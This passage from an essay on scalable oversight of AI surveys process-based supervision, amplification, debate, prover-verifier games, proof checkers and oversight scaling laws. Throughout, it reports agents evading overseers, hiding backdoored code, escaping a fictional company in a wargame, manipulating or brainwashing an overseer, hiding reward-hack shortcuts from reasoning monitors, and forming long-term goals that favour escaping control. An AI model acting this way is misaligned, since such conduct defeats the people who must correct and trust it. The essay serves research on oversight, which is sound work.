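One commentator compared the loss of ability to what happens in ordinary management, where employers lose much of what their most capable staff could do because they insist on understanding the work, and often think the loss is worthwhile. Byrnes replied that process-based supervision is stranger than any relationship between a manager and an employee. Even a lazy employee knows that someone will read an email and that the boss will be there next week. The agent he describes acts as if the world will end just before it presses "Send" and the boss will then judge the unsent email.

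### Karnofsky's case for accepting the cost

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) considers what a leading AI company could do if it were about to build extremely powerful systems. One tool he describes is process-based training, which rewards an agent for plans that make sense and look good to people, regardless of how well they would work. To cheat, the agent has to fool the person reading the plan. Karnofsky thinks this review process is much simpler to protect than everything an agent might manipulate in the outside world.

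Karnofsky gives the example of an agent asked to design a solar panel at least twice as cost-efficient as existing ones. It could produce hard-to-understand code and detailed instructions for factory workers, and say only that its instructions have worked in the past. Or it could explain the engineering well enough for a team to work out the rest independently. He wants agents to do something closer to the second. An agent that explained its aircraft design this way would give the overseer some of the background needed to judge the question about bolts, but it would have to spend part of its effort on teaching.

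Karnofsky classed such agents as limited systems that might still be powerful enough for important jobs, such as improving cybersecurity or finding new ideas for alignment. He didn't claim that they would match unrestricted agents, and he thought it possible, but not very likely, that limited systems would be all the company needed.

In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Karnofsky gives Byrnes a more detailed procedure. The agent carries out most steps without anyone rating them. Occasionally, developers pick a step at random and have the agent generate several alternatives. They examine its reasoning and reinforce the alternative they like best, without knowing how any of them would turn out. The overseer compares a few of the agent's own proposals, not a million, and can spend a long time on each comparison. This makes the overseer's task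 easier, but the overseer still can't tell from it which question about bolts would help.

Karnofsky also claims only the modest benefit that training won't specifically reinforce dangerous behaviour, though it may reinforce work that looks better than it is. Byrnes objected that this isn't guaranteed if the agent can use the internet while deciding what to propose. It might break into a website to read a paywalled textbook, suggest a better first step, and earn a higher rating. Byrnes therefore wanted to cut the agent off from the outside world while it thinks. It could read a stored copy of the internet, but it would have to propose any other research, just as it would have to propose the $225 purchase. Karnofsky suggested restricting it only while it generates alternatives for a check.

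### What kind of agent they have in mind

Byrnes and Karnofsky expect different kinds of AI. Byrnes assumes that powerful systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks human brains do. He tells readers who expect something more like language-model agents to form their own opinions. He understood Karnofsky to hope that systems trained mostly to predict text could become powerful enough. Karnofsky replied that his safety argument would still apply to an agent trained only by reinforcement, as long as all the feedback came from process-based checks.

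The argument about lost ability depends more on the kind of agent. If approval is an agent's only source of useful habits, nothing leads it to prefer the good question about bolts to the 999 others. A language model trained on engineers' writing would tend to ask what engineers ask. If a fifth of its proposals were useful, about 96% of those the same overseer approved would be useful, compared with 8% before. Such training helps less with work that people have never done or written about, because the model would have learned no useful habits for it.

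Byrnes thought the AI systems of 2023 might lose no ability, or even gain some, by relying on the overseer's foresight. He expected the loss to become very large only for much more capable systems. He also worried that there were good counterarguments he hadn't looked hard enough to find.

Ngo's estimate of how much ability is lost depends on assumptions about training. He expected most training to happen in simulation, where agents can easily try out actions and see the results. He also assumed that agents would be good at tracing a late reward back to the action that earned it. If they turned out to be bad at this, he said, approval would look more competitive, because the overseer rates each action directly.

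### Ideas the overseer has no words for

Farquhar and colleagues expect the loss to be smaller partly because plans are easier to judge than to make. In a blog post about the method, they add that an agent may use strategies that require working faster or at a larger scale than people can. It may also invent a strategy and explain to people why it would work. In such cases the overseer still has to predict, but checking the agent's forecast can be much easier than producing one.

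A comment on the post suggests that overseers who rate an agent's reasoning could encourage this by rating a leap they can't follow below a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct. The agent would then take longer but still reach the conclusion, provided that it could find steps small enough for the overseers to follow.

Byrnes doubts that an agent working far beyond current science could rely on this. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, an agent inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase that means nothing to the overseer. The objection is about the overseer's ability to judge the idea, because the overseer can't forecast where it leads without understanding it.

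It also goes beyond his earlier objection about bolts, in which the overseer checked finished proposals. Here, a learned model of the overseer sits inside the agent and rates ideas as the agent thinks of them. Byrnes estimates that this would take billions or trillions of ratings, far more than people could provide. If the agent dropped every idea this model couldn't follow, it might never reach a result that the real overseer could have understood.

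One reader replied that the agent also started without the concept. Either the concept is nonsense and the overseer is right to reject it, or the agent built it from other concepts that are hopefully easier to understand. Developers could therefore reward the agent for explanations that the simulated overseer understands well enough to repeat the experiments.

This seems workable for a concept a few steps beyond what the overseer knows, since students learn unfamiliar science in much the same way. It would be slow for a long chain of new concepts, and the explanations would have to be honest. In Jiaxin Wen's experiment, training for human approval made language models better at defending wrong answers. Requiring that the overseer be able to repeat the experiments gives some protection against this, but only for ideas that someone can test easily.

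### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone. Players normally make this move closer to the edge of the board. According to *what was so great about move 37*, an online discussion, commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then called it a known mistake, and finally approved of it. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one commentator told viewers they might be seeing "an original move". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, found it odd at first and then beautiful.

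Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000, so an agent that copied human players would almost never have played it. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then played against itself and learned from who won. This taught it to estimate the chance of winning from positions no person had rated. Nobody had to understand why the move was good, because the agent did the foreseeing and the overseer only had to know the rules for deciding the winner.

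The professionals had the context and concepts they needed and lacked only foresight, but their rules of thumb counted against the move. An approval-directed agent would have played it only if they had rated it above more than 300 other legal moves. Fan Hui's change of mind suggests that a strong player can come to appreciate such a move fairly quickly, though ranking a move first is harder than finding it beautiful.

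An overseer with a better forecaster, such as the later Go program KataGo, might well have approved Move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis in which KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so the foresight would still have come from training on outcomes, in a different program. Farquhar and colleagues think the move would have been difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA.

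They also point out that Go is unusual because its reward is perfectly specified, so a move that wins games is good even if it baffles people. When the reward is flawed, a baffling action that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw, and people can't always tell which. The loan agents that secretly used nationality, for example, scored higher than the ones that didn't. Move 37 therefore shows how much ability can be lost by requiring approval in a game where approval offers almost no safety benefit.

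An agent can miss a brilliant move and still keep some advantage over people. If it played only moves its overseers approved after hours of analysis, it would probably have missed Move 37, but it might still have beaten Lee Sedol, who had about two hours for the whole game.

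## Making the overseer stronger: AI assistance, debate and proof checkers

If the weaker of agent and overseer limits performance, one answer is to strengthen the overseer whenever the agent improves. Shah's reply to Ngo relied on this because it covered only agents weaker than their overseers. The agents can provide much of the help the overseer needs.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's plan for strengthening the overseer is called iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines its basic operation, Amp(M), as a person answering a question with help from the current agent, M. The person can split the question up, give the parts to several copies of M and combine their answers. Developers then train a new agent on the results, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new agent.

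Suppose the first agent can tell whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it. A person can then check a ten-line argument by giving one line to each of ten copies of the agent. The developers train a second agent to judge ten-line arguments directly. With ten copies of that agent, the person can check a hundred lines, and after another round of training, a thousand. The person only has to divide the work and combine the verdicts.

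In the imitative version, the new agent learns to give the answers that Amp(M) gave. If training worked perfectly and went on forever, the result would match an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The imitation ceiling would still apply, but at the level of a vast organisation instead of one person.

In the approval-based version, the new agent proposes answers and learns to maximise the ratings that Amp(M) gives them. Hubinger thinks this could produce a more capable agent, because people can recognise good ideas they would never have had. It could also produce a worse one, if the agent learns to propose ideas that sound convincing but are bad. People will notice if such ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, the method will look better than it is. As a safeguard, the person can answer first, then rate the agent's answer by how closely it matches their own. That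 removes the incentive to persuade, but it also turns the method back into the imitative version, with the same limit on the agent's capability.

Amplification works only if people can split hard judgements into easier ones. Proof checking splits well, since people can check each line separately. Hubinger doubts that a tree of people passing questions around could reproduce flashes of insight. The same doubt applies to the unfamiliar concepts in Byrnes's nanotechnology example.

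The errors must also not build up from round to round. Suppose that the first agent misjudges 1% of lines, that one misjudged line spoils the verdict on the whole argument, and that each new agent copies the verdicts exactly. About 10% of verdicts on ten-line arguments are then wrong, and about 63% of verdicts on hundred-line arguments. The person can reduce this by giving each line to three copies and taking a majority vote. If the copies err independently at rate $e_k$, a vote is wrong about $3e_k^2$ of the time, so the error rate for the next agent is roughly

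$$e_{k+1} \approx 10 \times 3e_k^2 = 30e_k^2.$$

This is smaller than $e_k$ only if $e_k$ is below 1/30. An error rate of 1% falls to 0.3% and keeps falling, while one of 5% rises to more than 7% and keeps rising. But copies of one agent usually don't err independently. If the agent believes the false factor rule, all three copies will accept the bad line, and the next agent will learn the same belief in training.

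Amplification doesn't guarantee that the overseer stays stronger than the agent, either. Hubinger points out that Amp(M) is at least as strong as M, but an agent trained on its answers could become stronger than the answers it learned from, for instance by finding a more compact way to produce them. Even a stronger overseer might miss something an agent is hiding, because hiding could be easier than detecting.

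### Debate and AI critics

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each is meant to point out the flaws in the other's argument so that the judge doesn't have to find them. Suppose the algebra tutor can't tell whether "$x + 3 = 4$ or $2 - x = 4$" follows from the equation. An opponent can point out that $2 \times 2 = 4$, although neither factor is 4. The tutor could not have found this objection but can easily check it. An AI critic also points out flaws, but doesn't defend an answer of its own.

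This fails if the opponent can't find the flaw. A debater might give a long argument that reaches a false conclusion, and so must contain a mistake, but nobody can locate it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with working out in 2025 conditions under which debate stays reliable despite such arguments.

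*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, debates between people did not improve the accuracy of judges who had little time. In 2023, human judges did better with debates than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, language models trained only to be persuasive helped both weaker models and people to judge correctly. Most of these experiments asked about a story that only the debaters could read, so the judge could get missing information from verified quotations. A judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning may get less help from debate.

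Some of the clearest measurements of AI critics from 2025 come from mathematics. In *ScalePRM*, checking each solution 16 times instead of once produced a better reward model. DeepSeek trained a critic to review another critic's objections, which made the objections more trustworthy but did not change the accuracy of the final marks.

### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the agent pulls ahead. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and an agent trying to get past it, and gave each language model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the agent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

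$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then estimated how each rating rises with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. From these trends they predicted how often an overseer would succeed against an agent whose Chatbot Arena rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the agent tries to do | Overseer's predicted success |
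|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge to pick the wrong side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being identified among five villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win. The trend in debate is more encouraging. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably more persuasive debaters. In the coding game, ability helped the agent more than the overseer because stronger agents were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

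The predictions already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Suppose that the last agent is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that overseers have a 200-point advantage in the game over agents of equal ability. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula gives these results:

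| Links in the chain | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

A chain of overseers works slightly better with two links than with one, but adding a third makes things worse. A chain doesn't help at all if overseers have no advantage over equally able agents. It helps a great deal only in games that strongly favour the overseer, which is a reason to look for tasks where checking is much easier than cheating.

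Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated the results for chains. They also instructed their agents to evade oversight, so the results apply better to catching a hostile agent than to training an ordinary one. An agent trained on approval will hide its mistakes only to the extent that hiding them earns higher ratings, although Jiaxin Wen's experiment suggests that hiding them often does.

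### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can also leave the overseer as it is and train the agent to write work that a weaker overseer can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics with two language models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a much smaller verifier.

In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained in two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned them for wrong solutions that did. The next round's verifier trained on the sneaky solutions to learn to recognize them as wrong.

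The researchers aimed for two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In the false-pass formula, soundness requires $f = 0$ even when the agent is trying to cheat. They could only approximate soundness, and they tested it by training new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. These provers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds.

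For comparison, the researchers trained a prover solely to give correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one solution. Its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, and after training people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's. The prover also solved many more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. For one task, it measures how much ability an agent gives up when a weaker overseer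 has to follow its work.

The verifier could be too small or too large. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

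Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small language model also helped people. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, training for human approval made people worse at catching wrong answers. One likely reason is that Kirchner's team had the correct answers, so the helpful prover gained nothing by making a wrong solution convincing. The need for correct answers is also the method's main limitation, because an overseer who needs help often doesn't have them.

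Kim and Lee avoided the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get right answers, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. The translator gets a higher reward for a convincing rewrite when the solver was right than when it was wrong. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single prover trained by a method like Kirchner's got 22.3%.

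That is a much larger loss than Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee suggest that part of it may have come from not letting the single prover reason before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test their readability on people. The translation also doesn't have to reflect how the solver reached its answer. That is harmless if the new argument is valid, but it means the overseer is checking the answer, not the solver's reasoning.

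### Proof checkers

A proof checker, such as the one for the language Lean, is a clear example of an overseer that can't do the task it oversees. It checks that each step follows logically, but it can't find proofs or identify which valid steps are useful. Still, unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts a wrong proof, however many attempts the agent makes.

In the algebra problem, a student who used the false factor rule would get full marks from an answer key, but Lean would reject the line because it doesn't follow. Lean would still accept a proof that $x = 1$ is a solution, even though the problem asks for every solution, so a person has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

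Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with the proof checker Lean as its overseer. A language model translated about a million written problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one by proposing steps and searching through what could follow. Lean checked the results, and the developers trained AlphaProof on the proofs that passed. This made it better at proposing steps, so it could prove harder statements. Mistranslated problems did little harm, because a proof of an unintended statement is still valid mathematics.

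For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations and learned from them before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. Some took days, far longer than contestants get. Lean served the same purpose as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo, and nobody had to foresee which steps would work.

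In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month, the proof was complete on 18 October and formalized in the proof checker Lean the next day. That check made the result certain, however few people could have followed the argument. But it doesn't show that Lean helped to train the models, since Lean checked a proof that already existed. The models may have learned to prove theorems from Lean, from graders of ordinary written proofs, from problems with known answers, or from some mixture, so their ability isn't evidence for training with proof checkers in the way that AlphaProof's is.

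### A learned checker for written proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the verifier, to check such proofs, then used it to train another model to write them. Experts first graded a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its predicted grade and $s$ the expert's.

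Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned full marks even if the problems it listed were imaginary. So the researchers trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the grade. Adding this judgement to the reward raised the meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's grades were no more accurate than before.

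The model that wrote the proofs had a similar weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an honest assessment of it. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails gets 0.24 out of 1, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. The model gets the most reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it answers.

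As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for the verifier to find. To keep up, the researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems it reported. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If the checks found no confirmed problem, it got a grade of 1. The researchers sent uncertain cases to experts or dropped them from the data. The verifier then trained on these grades, so that it could learn to find in one reading the problems that had previously taken many.

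This is close to iterated amplification, except that extra computing time replaces the person. In the last two rounds, automatic grades entirely replaced human ones, and Shao, Luo and colleagues report that in spot checks these grades agreed well with the experts' judgments.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. To get these results, it started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the scores didn't come from the verifier.

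A learned verifier still isn't a sound checker. If it misses a certain flaw at random half the time, 64 checks will almost certainly catch it. But if it can't detect that kind of flaw, the proof will pass all 64 checks, and the automatic grades will train the next verifier to accept such proofs. The experts' grades suggest that flaws of this kind were rare in contest problems. They may be more common in unfamiliar areas of mathematics, where fewer experts could catch them.

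### Judging research

Often no program can check the work and experts disagree about what is good, as when deciding which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The discussions, along with dropping scores that the researchers weren't confident about, raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. So human colleagues, as well as AI systems, can help an overseer.

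Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of them, and almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by drawing each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. A more common method, which counts only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

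The format may explain part of the models' difficulty. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. When they answered the same question, the models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each proposal stuck to the question. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

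Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance as judges. With only 92 pairs, though, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which model judges best.

The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would succeed. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgement or may have detected something they missed, and the labels can't distinguish between the two. Training a model on more of these labels would probably raise its score, but would also teach it any prejudice the researchers share.

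Models do much better at research when they can use experimental results to correct their mistakes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The models saw each result before choosing the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin is uncertain. The problems were fixed in advance, so the models did not have to decide which problems were worth studying.

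Political science shows the same split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better research questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to get around the lack of a checker by comparing models' research proposals with later publications. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind on specific methods. This comparison needs no panel of judges, but it still rewards agreement with the field. A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 may be a bad idea or one that everybody overlooked, and the benchmark counts both as misses.

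## Whether ability can outgrow the overseer while values stay put

Results can show whether an agent's predictions were right, but not whether its values are. When a research proposal divides a panel of experts, it will eventually succeed or fail, and the result will show who judged it better. Similarly, if an agent planning a railway underestimates the cost of a tunnel, the mistake will show up in the bills, and training on such results will improve its estimates. But if the agent cares too little about a village that the line would destroy, the railway will still work, and the mistake will come to light only if somebody objects.

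Feedback from the world can correct an agent's ability, but only an overseer can correct its values. To judge better than its overseer, an agent has to rely less on the overseer's judgement. The worry is that whatever lets it do so also removes the only check on its values.

On paper, ability and values separate cleanly. Hugh's approval of an action combines a forecast of its outcomes with an opinion of how good they are:

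$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_o P_H(o \mid s,a)\, U_H(o).$$

$P_H$ is the probability Hugh gives to each outcome $o$, and $U_H$ is the value he puts on it. Suppose he values a dry tunnel at 1, a flooded one at 0, and a route through the village at 0.6. He thinks the tunnel has a 50% chance of flooding, so he rates it 0.5 and prefers the village route. Arthur has studied the geology and puts the chance at 5%. If Arthur uses his own forecast but keeps Hugh's values, the tunnel scores 0.95. He then chooses the tunnel against Hugh's rating, as Hugh would have wanted if he had known the geology.

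A rating combines Hugh's beliefs and values into one number. Someone who was sure the tunnel would stay dry, but valued a dry tunnel at only 0.5, would give the same rating as Hugh. An agent could therefore mistake one of Hugh's values for an error about geology and "correct" it. Its tunnels would stay dry, so the results wouldn't reveal the mistake. Developers could ask Hugh to rate outcomes separately from actions, but that works only for outcomes he understands.

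### Better at finding actions, or better at judging them

The worry doesn't apply to every agent that outperforms its overseer. The bowling agents played better than their trainers, and AlphaProof finds proofs that Lean could never find, but in both cases the overseer still judged the work. These agents are better than their overseers at finding good actions. The check on them is as good as the overseer's judgement, although a hard enough search will also find actions that the overseer wrongly approves.

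Making an agent better than its overseer at judging actions requires replacing the overseer's approval with another reward. To get Move 37, AlphaGo's developers had to reward wins instead of asking professionals to approve each move. This was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. For the railway, developers would have to replace Hugh's approval with something measurable, such as cost or journey time, and neither takes the village into account.

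Even here, removing a check doesn't change an agent's values unless something else pushes them away from where they started. In MONA's coding experiment, the overseer gave no guidance on whether tests covered the whole problem, and the agent kept writing reasonable tests because training gave it no incentive to stop. A reward that leaves out the village could change an agent's values, but so could a reward with no obvious connection to the trait that changes.

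*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such side effects using the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $z$ is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how strongly training favours an answer and $\bar w$ is its average. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound overconfident. Overall, 50% sound overconfident. If training keeps only the right answers, the covariance is 0.05 and $\bar w$ is 0.5, so the share rises by 0.1, to 60%. Nobody rewarded overconfidence. A person reading the answers could object to it, but an answer key can't.

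### Which Hugh the agent consults

Whether an agent keeps Hugh's values depends partly on whether it uses his present or future judgment. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes presents Abram Demski's 2018 distinction between maximising the approval Hugh will give later and judging plans by Hugh's present standards. Suppose a brainwashed Hugh would rate everything 1, but today's Hugh would rate the plan to brainwash him 0. Hugh would rate an honest plan 0.7 both now and after it is carried out. An agent that maximises later approval would choose brainwashing, while one that uses Hugh's present standards would choose the honest plan.

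Demski based this on an older problem called wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. An agent that wants a high output from its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, can edit the formula to get it. Designers can prevent this by making the agent use its current formula to score every plan, including any plan to edit the formula. Demski calls the formula-editing problem the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is manipulation of a human judge, and using the judge's present standards is meant to solve it in the same way.

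Unlike the formula, though, Hugh isn't inside the agent, so the agent has to consult a learned model of him. Byrnes asks what happens when that model differs from the real Hugh. Using Hugh's present standards removes the reason to manipulate him, but the agent can still choose plans that Hugh would rate lower than the model predicts.

Byrnes thinks people sometimes do the same thing. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's praise and could get it by deceiving him. But when Alex considers the deception, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Other motives may still outweigh this imagined judgement, but it counts against the plan even if Alex is certain to get away with it.

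In the comments, Byrnes extends the example to a string theorist whose conduct depends partly on what Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of. Neither could evaluate string theory, though either would have an opinion about faking results. If theorists do behave this way, their ability has far outgrown the imagined overseer's, while some of the overseer's values still guide their work.

One commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was describing something brains can do and had no plan for building it into a machine. Another commenter suggested that an AI system might learn to seek the approval of other copies of itself, whose values could then drift together. The first objection seems strong, and the human example doesn't answer it, because the theorist also lives among colleagues who are about as clever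 and can object to bad conduct.

Preserving Hugh's present standards would be a bad idea if it also preserved his present ignorance. Christiano answered that an approval-directed agent lets its overseer change whenever the overseer approves of the change. Hugh would presumably approve of learning geology and disapprove of being brainwashed. Christiano expected the overseer to become wiser this way while keeping the same values. A reader of his essay saw a weakness in letting Hugh name a replacement. A manipulator who couldn't influence every decision might still persuade Hugh to hand over the role once, and every later decision would then follow the manipulator's standards.

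### Reasoning steps that need approval too

Christiano also noticed that an agent can take only approved actions and still pursue goals in its reasoning. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur might run whatever calculation he expects to help, whether or not Hugh would approve of it. Christiano proposed internal approval-direction, in which Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would give a high rating to the decision to run it.

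Suppose Hugh overrates railway plans that come with tidy maps. If Arthur searches freely for the plan with the highest predicted rating, he will discover this and draw tidy maps. With internal approval-direction, Hugh would have to approve a step such as "look for features that Hugh overrates", and he wouldn't. An action that exploits Hugh's mistake might win his approval, but it wouldn't win what Christiano called "approval for approved reasons".

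Arthur can't base every operation on Hugh's approval, because working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of a computer's memory to another itself requires moving numbers. Christiano accepted that Arthur would follow fixed instructions and simple rules of thumb at the lowest levels. He also expected that an agent built from many approval-directed parts could make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he counted this as an advantage. This is perhaps the most hopeful picture of ability outgrowing an overseer, since Hugh could still follow each step of a decision he couldn't understand as a whole.

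A commenter couldn't see how this would avoid errors in the ratings of Hugh, the overseer, instead of moving them down a level. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions, which is the purpose of iterated amplification, but that even a stupid process will find actions Hugh misjudges if it searches long enough.

The commenter seems right about accidental exploitation. Hugh would approve of both "draw another map" and "keep the plan I would like best". Repeating those two steps a thousand times would find the tidy map as surely as a deliberate search for his weaknesses. Internal approval-direction helps more against an agent that sets out to exploit Hugh, provided he can see its real reasoning. In Google's accidental experiment with Gemini, penalising the written reasoning led the model to mention its shortcuts less often, but it did not take fewer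 of them.

### How short-sighted training could produce long-term goals

Christiano's proposal specifies how an agent should reason, but training mostly controls which behaviour gets rewarded, and different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, yet Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that an agent trained this way would probably still come to care about what happens in the distant future.

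His argument starts from the auditors, who rate an agent's proposed steps partly by what they expect each step to lead to. Their expectations have some connection with what will happen, so an agent can predict its ratings better if it forms its own expectations about the future. Those expectations then correlate with reward, and the agent may start to want the outcomes themselves. In the lidar project, for example, proposals that bring a cheap sensor closer tend to get good ratings, so the agent may come to want a cheap sensor.

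Byrnes grants that training would discourage the agent from ever giving up a good rating now for the sake of the sensor later. But in normal conditions the desire helps the agent write proposals that auditors like, so even myopic training strengthens it. The desire conflicts with getting a good rating only in unusual situations, such as when the agent sees a way to escape its auditors' control. A very capable agent might succeed at the first attempt, and then the corrective feedback would come too late.

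The agent would also have learned many of the skills this requires. If it can think for hours before each proposal, training rewards it for planning, inventing strategies, knowing what it is confused about and predicting how the audit will go. It would have practised these skills only in a restricted environment, but Byrnes doesn't expect that to stop it from using them elsewhere.

Which goal an agent ends up with may depend on accidents of training. Byrnes expects the learning methods he considers to follow a "finders keepers" rule, in which an agent tends to keep the first goal it finds when several explain past rewards equally well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training history shapes later goals, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features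 were one influence on those goals, which fits the idea that agents learn to pursue whatever is easiest to notice.

Karnofsky thought that, under process-based training, goals that generalise badly were noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewards that reinforce the wrong outcomes. He also suggested that such training might give the agent fewer misleading goals to learn. Byrnes replied that this could be true, but would only show that outcome-based training is even worse. He was willing to be optimistic about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, because it would probably plan only in ways typical of people, but he doubted that such a system could become powerful enough to matter.

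Myopic training might also produce an agent that cares only about immediate reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes itself as speculation, considers an agent that pursues high reinforcement on each individual action instead of high reward over a whole task. Such an agent wouldn't have Hugh's values, even though it wouldn't need a long-term plan.

### What one model learned from its graders

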